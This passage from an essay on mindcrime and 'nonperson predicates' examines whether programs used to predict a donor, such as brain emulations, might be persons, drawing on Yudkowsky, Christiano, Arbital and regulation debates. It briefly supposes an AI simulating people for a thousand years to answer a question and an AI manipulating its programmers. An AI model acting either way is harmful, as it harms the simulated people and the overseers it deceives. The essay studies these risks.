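4. An algorithm that could always detect the property could therefore always tell whether a program stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

A wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essay, has at times cited Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can perfectly distinguish people from nonpeople. This isn't quite right, because the theorem covers only properties of a program's input-output behaviour, and on most views being a person is not such a property. The lookup table and the emulation give the same replies, but most people who think the emulation is a person would say the table is not.

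However, a similar proof works for personhood directly. If the new program runs H and then the woman's emulation, and the emulation is a person but H isn't, the program creates a person only if H stops. So no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it creates a person. Another version of the wiki entry makes the better argument, which is that no algorithm can predict whether every program stops.

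None of this rules out a nonperson predicate, because it can return "don't know" for a program like that one. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Nonperson Predicates*, a later discussion of the essay, describes a cautious algorithm that searches for a proof up to some limit and returns "unknown" if it finds none. Many programming languages have checkers of this kind, which reject some harmless programs to rule out certain errors.

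The proof also depends on allowing programs that might run forever. If the fundraiser's computer always stops after a fixed number of steps, an algorithm could in principle settle whether H finishes in time. But the simplest way to find out what a program does in ten minutes is to run it for that long, and he would still need to know what makes a program a person.

### Loopholes

Arbital warns against saving work by clearing a whole class of programs at once, such as all models of gravity, if the class is *Turing-complete*, meaning that its members can carry out any computation. An enormous system of orbiting bodies could encode a computer that runs a person. Clearing the parts of a program separately doesn't help either. A commenter in the later discussion points out that 3,510 transistors might be a 6502, a processor found in early home computers, even though no single transistor is a computer.

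A regulator can largely avoid this problem by limiting model size. In *Computation Hazards* (2012), a forum post about harms that might arise merely from running very large computations, Altair worried that a program exploring every strategy in a Turing-complete game would eventually simulate people. A commenter replied that such games are Turing-complete only on infinite or very large boards, and that any machine built on a normal chess or Go board would be trivial. Similarly, a regulator could clear every model of gravity with fewer than a hundred bodies, or every statistical formula with fewer than a thousand numbers.

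A more serious problem arises if the controller searches for the best model that the test will clear. Arbital calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. If a rule forbids someone's preferred option, the next best option is likely to resemble it. A fundraiser who is forbidden to simulate the woman's neurons might use a model of her larger circuits instead. If the rule forbids that too, his software might find a permitted "model of gravity" that secretly encodes her.

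Suppose the controller's software considers a million candidate models, and the test wrongly clears only one that is a person. If persons make the best predictors of persons, the software will select that model, and he will run it ten thousand times. So a low error rate on typical programs isn't enough to keep him from running a person.

The risk of accidentally creating a person inside a model depends on how hard the controller searches for one that predicts well. Someone who fits a single formula to past donations is unlikely to do so. A regulator could also treat surprising accuracy as a warning. If a supposed table of averages starts predicting the woman as well as an emulation would, someone should find out why before running it again.

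The commenter who mentioned transistors suggested giving up on certainty and copying spam filters. A spam filter learns from messages that people have sorted, then estimates the probability that a new message is spam. A similar filter for programs could give partial scores to those with some features of persons. Another commenter objected that training the filter requires examples of nonpersons, so somebody must already be able to identify them. The first replied that a filter could make some mistakes and still be useful. That is true of email, where people can read a message and see that it was misclassified. We could confidently label a pocket calculator as a nonperson, but nobody can reliably label the programs that are hard to classify. The first commenter also admitted that training the filter might involve deliberately creating persons.

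### Checking without creating anyone

An obvious way to check whether a program is a person is to run it and ask whether it is conscious. As a commenter on Arbital notes, if the program is a person, the tester has then already done the harm, even if the verdict is "don't know". According to *Computation Hazards*, more sophisticated tests might also simulate a person, either by running parts of the program or by building a model of a person for comparison.

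Testing whether a program contains a person before running it seems to start a regress. Running the test S on the program π is itself a computation, which might contain a person, so the tester would first have to run S on that computation, and this second check would need checking too.

The regress ends if people can verify the first test for themselves. For example, a test might count the numbers stored in a model and clear any model with fewer than a thousand. Counting them doesn't create a person, whatever the model contains. But tests this simple can clear only fairly simple models. If the fundraiser wants to run a huge network that predicts the woman well, the test may have to analyze in detail what the network does, and it is much harder to be sure that this analysis is harmless.

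### Asking a machine to decide

A controller might hope that an advanced AI could tell him which models are persons. When a commenter asked Yudkowsky why an AI couldn't figure this out, he replied that it would have to understand consciousness "without ever simulating anything conscious". Arbital gives the example of asking an AI to predict what we would say about personhood if we had a thousand years to think about it. The AI might answer by simulating people for a thousand years. A controller who tolerated this until the AI had the answer might already have harmed an enormous number of people.

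Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued about this in the comments on Arbital's entry. Christiano asked him to consider the first AI that could predict reasonably well how Yudkowsky would answer questions of the form "Might X constitute mindcrime?" It would flag every real case of mindcrime as a possible one and clear most useful computations. Christiano found it implausible that such a system would itself do significant moral harm, and if it didn't, he saw no chicken-and-egg problem.

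Yudkowsky thought that answering these questions well would take nearly all the abilities of a fully safe AI. He said that training a system to answer them by brute force might easily involve simulating trillions of versions of him.

Christiano replied that a rough understanding would be enough to avoid the worst cases. Suppose an AI's goal is to bring about whatever an idealised Yudkowsky would approve of after a thousand years of thought. The AI doesn't have to simulate those thousand years to realise that he would object to the simulation. It could rule out cases like this and ask humans about the doubtful ones. It could also consider why it was running a computation, because computations meant to predict what a person will do are more suspicious than most. The AI wouldn't need to classify every program correctly, as long as asking about the marginal cases, or avoiding them, took little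 effort compared with the rest of the project. Christiano added that an AI able to crush humanity but unable to reason this way would be catastrophic for other reasons.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded, because he thought an AI could record many of his remarks about consciousness and still be confused about how to apply them to programs. He also thought an imperfect definition of a person would leave loopholes, and that the best model that fell outside the definition would be unusually likely to be a person. He asked which abilities the AI would develop, and in what order, without simulating people along the way.

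Christiano seems right about the obvious cases. Language models trained on text now answer many questions about people's moral views, and there is no sign that this took trillions of detailed simulations of anyone. Such an AI could presumably recognise that running a copy of the woman's brain is morally risky. It is less clear whether it could judge the moral risk of running a large statistical model whose probabilities for fear, belief and intention all affect each other. Yudkowsky's question about the order of development is still a good one for such cases.

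Even if Christiano is right about AI in general, his answer helps the fundraiser less. An AI with many tasks might lose little by avoiding doubtful simulations of people. The fundraiser's only task is to predict a person, so everything he wants to run is suspect by Christiano's standard. Christiano also had in mind an AI motivated to avoid the harm, whereas the fundraiser may just want permission to go ahead.

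### Simpler limits

A regulator could instead set limits that don't require anyone to identify persons. The table compares four.

| Limit | What the controller loses | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum size for models | Little if the limit admits good statistical models; much more if it excludes large language models | An auditor with access to his computers |
| No models of minds outside a narrow safe class | Most of his ability to plan around the target's beliefs and wishes | The developer at best, and perhaps nobody for a trained network |
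| Group statistics only | Whatever he would gain from knowing the individual | An auditor who can see the data and how he obtained it |
| Locked brain scans | Emulations of particular people | Whoever holds the scans |

*Computation Hazards* recommends limiting the complexity or size of computations, at least while researchers work on something better. The human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, so an emulation that stored one byte for each would need about 100 terabytes. A limit of one terabyte would prevent such an emulation and still allow many language models. But if consciousness depends on interactions between thoughts rather than neurons, a person might fit in much less space, and nobody knows the minimum. Altair admitted having no idea how small a program with moral status could be.

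The limit should apply to memory or total computation, not speed. If the fundraiser could only use a slow computer, an emulation would take longer to read his letter but would have just as much subjective time to be afraid of it.

Altair also mentions a program that would reject any algorithm if part of it matched the structure of the human genome. Such a match would be easy to check for, but the program would miss the fundraiser's emulation, which reproduces the woman's neurons without using her DNA.

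A stricter option, which Arbital suggests, is to build a limited AI that doesn't model other minds, or perhaps even itself, except with a narrow class of models that are almost certainly not sentient. One attraction is that such an AI would be worse at manipulating its programmers, but this is also the main drawback for a controller trying to influence someone. The restriction would interfere with innocent tasks too, since even following the instructions on a toaster oven can involve working out what their writer meant. It would also be hard to enforce, because a network trained only to predict donations might come to represent donors' beliefs without anyone intending it to.

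A rule that permits only group statistics is easier to enforce. In the large political experiments described earlier, adding a profile of the individual increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, so the rule might make an ordinary campaign only slightly less effective. It would limit a controller more if success depended on one guarded person's private concerns.

The rule would be meaningless unless the auditor set a minimum group size. Twenty yes-or-no facts divide a country of 50 million people into about a million groups, with an average of 48 people in each. With 26 facts there are more groups than people, so the woman could be the only member of hers. That would be bad for her privacy, but it would not make the 26 digits a person. For preventing mind crime, the source of the statistics matters more than the group size, because the fundraiser could fill in his table by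 running emulations.

Rules about brain scans could stop him earlier. A custodian, such as a hospital, might keep the woman's scan encrypted and let outsiders ask only about small regions of her brain, so that none of them could run the whole scan. The custodian could also log every request. One leak would defeat the system, since anyone with a copy of the scan could run it in secret. A Gizmodo article on the ethics of brain emulation warns that people might illegally copy digital minds and dispute who owns a scan. These rules would not affect present-day fundraisers, because nobody can yet scan a whole human brain in enough detail.

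Locking up the woman's scan also wouldn't stop a controller from creating somebody else. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of willing volunteers. Emma is not a copy of any of them. A controller could therefore get permission for every scan and still create a person who hadn't given permission.

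### When the answer is "don't know"

Sooner or later the fundraiser will want to run a model that no test has cleared. Suppose each run has a 1 per cent chance of containing a person. The expected number of persons in ten thousand runs is

10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

If each run lasts ten minutes, the expected total is nearly 17 hours of a person's life. A fundraiser who described the risk as "only 1 per cent" would be leaving out how many simulations he ran.

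The chances that each run contains a person are not independent, because all the runs use the same kind of program on the same kind of computer. *Replication Ethics* (2017) notes that a brain emulation is not necessarily conscious unless one takes a functionalist view of consciousness. If the right kind of functionalism is true, all ten thousand runs contain a person, and if biological theorists are right, none do. So there is a 99 per cent chance that he creates nobody and a 1 per cent chance that he creates ten thousand people. If the chances were independent, like separate rolls of a die, the number of persons would almost certainly be close to 100, and the probability of creating nobody would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

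The expected number is still 100, so someone who cares only about expected harm should be equally worried either way. But someone who thinks we should take special care to avoid the worst outcomes will be more worried if either all the runs are persons or none are. The fundraiser may prefer that case, since he will probably have harmed no one. Research is also more valuable in that case, because a discovery about one run would apply to all of them.

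The controller can't reduce the expected harm by spreading his trials over different kinds of model. If he uses ten kinds, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being a person, the expected number of persons stays at 100, but the chance that he harms at least one rises from 1 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) sets out a similar calculation for suffering:

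net suffering risk = *p*(C) × *n* × *d*,

where *p*(C) is the probability that a type of system is conscious, *n* is how many there are, and *d* is how much they might suffer. This is a useful reminder that a low probability doesn't make a risk small. The difficulty is that nobody knows what the probability is. The fundraiser might say it is one in a billion, but it is hard to see how he could justify this for an emulation when many philosophers think functionalism is true. Bradley and Saad argue that science may never conclusively refute the view that consciousness requires biology, but that an emulation of a human brain would nevertheless deserve serious moral consideration.

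### How much caution is reasonable

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) offers a principle of assuming the most for deciding how to treat virtual animals. As BioEdge quotes it, researchers should assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and treat it accordingly, so an emulated mouse would get the same protection as a laboratory mouse. If the fundraiser followed this principle, he would have to treat the woman's emulation as he would treat the woman. He couldn't secretly test threatening letters on it or delete it afterwards.

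The principle has the advantage of not requiring a theory of consciousness or a probability estimate. Its requirements are less clear for models that are not emulations. A table of average donations doesn't reproduce a particular brain, and it would be absurd to assume that the table shares the donors' mental properties. So the principle gives a clear answer for a copy of the woman's brain but not for a large network that has learned to answer as she would.

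Debates about brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, have produced rival principles. *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* would let researchers treat organoids like other stem cell tissue until the organoids become conscious, and restrict research after that. But enforcing this rule requires a way to tell when consciousness begins, which the fundraiser lacks.

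The philosopher Jonathan Birch defends a precautionary principle. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* explains that if an action might cause very serious harm, we should require only a little evidence before taking steps to avoid it. Birch also wants precautions to be proportionate. According to *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, this lets regulators consider the importance of the research and doesn't require them to restrict organoids that show no plausible signs of sentience.

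The fundraiser would find it fairly hard to show that using an emulation was proportionate. A scientist might argue that an emulation was the only way to find a treatment for dementia, but the fundraiser wants a slightly better letter, and he could get most of the benefit from a statistical model.

A moral code based on Aaronson's proposal to protect whatever can't be replaced would avoid the question of consciousness, but it would let the fundraiser frighten a backed-up emulation as often as he liked.

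Critics object that extreme caution forbids too much. The commenter who proposed a spam filter thought that anyone who wanted to be completely safe would have to rule out nearly everything, and might as well use a test that never clears a program. The writer Brian Tomasik, quoted in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2019), thinks that preventing all suffering in simple computational processes seems impossible without giving up computation. Even a tiny chance per program can look alarming across many programs. If every ordinary program had a one in a billion chance of being a person, a company that ran a trillion programs would create a thousand people on average.

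One could reasonably reply that precaution should begin with some positive reason to suspect a mind. We have no such reason for a spreadsheet, but we have several for an emulation, which would work much like a brain and say it was afraid for much the same reasons the woman would. Any threshold between the two will be somewhat arbitrary, but a regulator doesn't need to set it exactly to see that the emulation is above it.

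A different objection is that the risk is worth taking. Another participant in the later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay argued that even trillions of deaths inside an AI would be nothing compared with the good lost by delaying a much better future. Many people would reject this argument even for an AI that could save the world. The fundraiser can't use it, because sending one woman a less persuasive letter would not make the world much worse.

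### Contented copies

If the fundraiser can't avoid creating people, he might try to treat them well. Arbital suggests that an AI could study consciousness while running only people who were happy, or at least not suffering, and storing them afterwards instead of discarding them. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports similar suggestions from Sandberg for virtual animals, such as giving them virtual painkillers or leaving out the systems that produce pain.

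Removing the emulated woman's capacity for distress would be kinder, but he could then no longer find out which letters work by distressing her. He could still test cheerful letters, but even these might upset her in ways he hadn't expected, so he would need to monitor the emulation while it ran. Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose that anyone dealing with digital minds should monitor measurements of their suffering and stop when these pass a threshold. They prefer internal measurements to the minds' own reports, because reports can be faked and everything inside a computer can in principle be measured. But somebody would have to know which measurements correspond to suffering, and they would detect it only after it had begun.

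Contented people can also be wronged. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company finds that Emma does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation, so it keeps returning her to that state. It also tricks her into thinking she has escaped, erases her memories and changes her values in a way that feels authentic to her. Emma might be cheerful for much of this, but most people would object to treating a human this way.

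The fundraiser would have particular trouble avoiding deception. The simulated woman has to believe she is at home with a real letter and real money. If he told her she was a simulation and the cheque was imaginary, her decision would no longer be a good predictor of the real woman's.

The controller would probably also have created some unhappy people before the first trial, so if he promised to run only happy copies, he would need to explain how he got the first one to work. Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems of brain emulation. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her thinking resembles even a dream or a psychosis, and about another million before it becomes coherent.

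### Storing copies

Storing the copies would at least make it possible to bring them back. If the fundraiser keeps only the original scan, each deletion erases the simulated woman's ten minutes of new memories, which Sandberg would call a partial death. Storing her at the end of each run would preserve those memories.

But a stored copy has no future unless someone restarts it. If the fundraiser never intends to restart it, it is hard to see what the woman in the file has gained. If he does, he will eventually have ten thousand people, all created to improve one letter, who remember the same childhood and expect to return to the same house. They would need computers to run on and something to do, possibly for decades.

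### Consent

He could ask the woman for permission before scanning her. If the model isn't a person, her consent can settle much of the matter. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, describe a chatbot that Strasser and others made from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, with his explicit consent. They agreed with him that nobody else would have access to it and that it would not outlive him, and they deleted it when he died. If the chatbot was not a person, Dennett's permission mattered most.

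The situation is different if the copy is a person. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation would be legally bound by a contract it had no part in signing, and whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped cooperating. Suppose the woman signs a form on Monday and the fundraiser scans her on Tuesday. Each copy remembers signing. Some may be content to go ahead, but others may change their minds once they realise that they are the copies he will delete.

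He might tell the copies that they already agreed. If a copy is a different person from the woman, this is false, because it was the woman who agreed. If it is the same person, it did agree, but people who take part in experiments can normally withdraw. So on either view, he should stop when a copy asks him to.

To give the copies a real chance to object, he would have to tell them what they are, which would spoil the predictions. He could wait until each copy had decided how much to give, then explain and ask whether it was willing to be deleted. But he would already have deceived it by then, and some copies might refuse. Even if only one in a thousand refused, he would have about ten people to look after.

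### The person he wants to influence

With a perfect nonperson predicate, the fundraiser could identify models he can run without harming anyone inside them, but he could still use what he learns to harm the woman. If he learns from his model that she gives most when she feels guilty about her late mother, and he writes a letter to make her feel that guilt, she has the same reason to object whether the model was an emulation or a spreadsheet.

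Karpus and Strasser describe a project that shows how intrusive a lifeless model can be. The artist group Laokoon obtained five years of an anonymous woman's Google searches and, without simulating anyone, used them to reconstruct her life for a film, with an actress in the leading role. They also used what they learned to reach her with a personalised message on Instagram. She agreed to meet the actress and found that the reconstruction was often strikingly accurate, even about how she had felt at particular times. She eventually insisted on ending the meeting because her own memories were getting mixed up with the version she was hearing.

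Using a model of someone to influence her is not always wrong. If the fundraiser discovers that the woman would like to support a hospice but doesn't know that there is one nearby, he can write and tell her. She would probably not mind finding out how he had chosen the letter, but she would have good reason to mind a letter that worked only because she didn't know what he was doing. Her consent to the scan wouldn't justify such a letter, since someone who lets a charity study her brain hasn't agreed to let it exploit whatever weaknesses it finds.

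Models that are not persons could even make things worse for the people they are used on. As long as accurate prediction requires creating people, a controller with a conscience has a reason not to attempt it, and a regulator has a reason to stop him. If someone found a model that was cheap to run, predicted the woman equally well and was certainly not a person, both reasons would disappear, and the fundraiser could use it on every household in the country.
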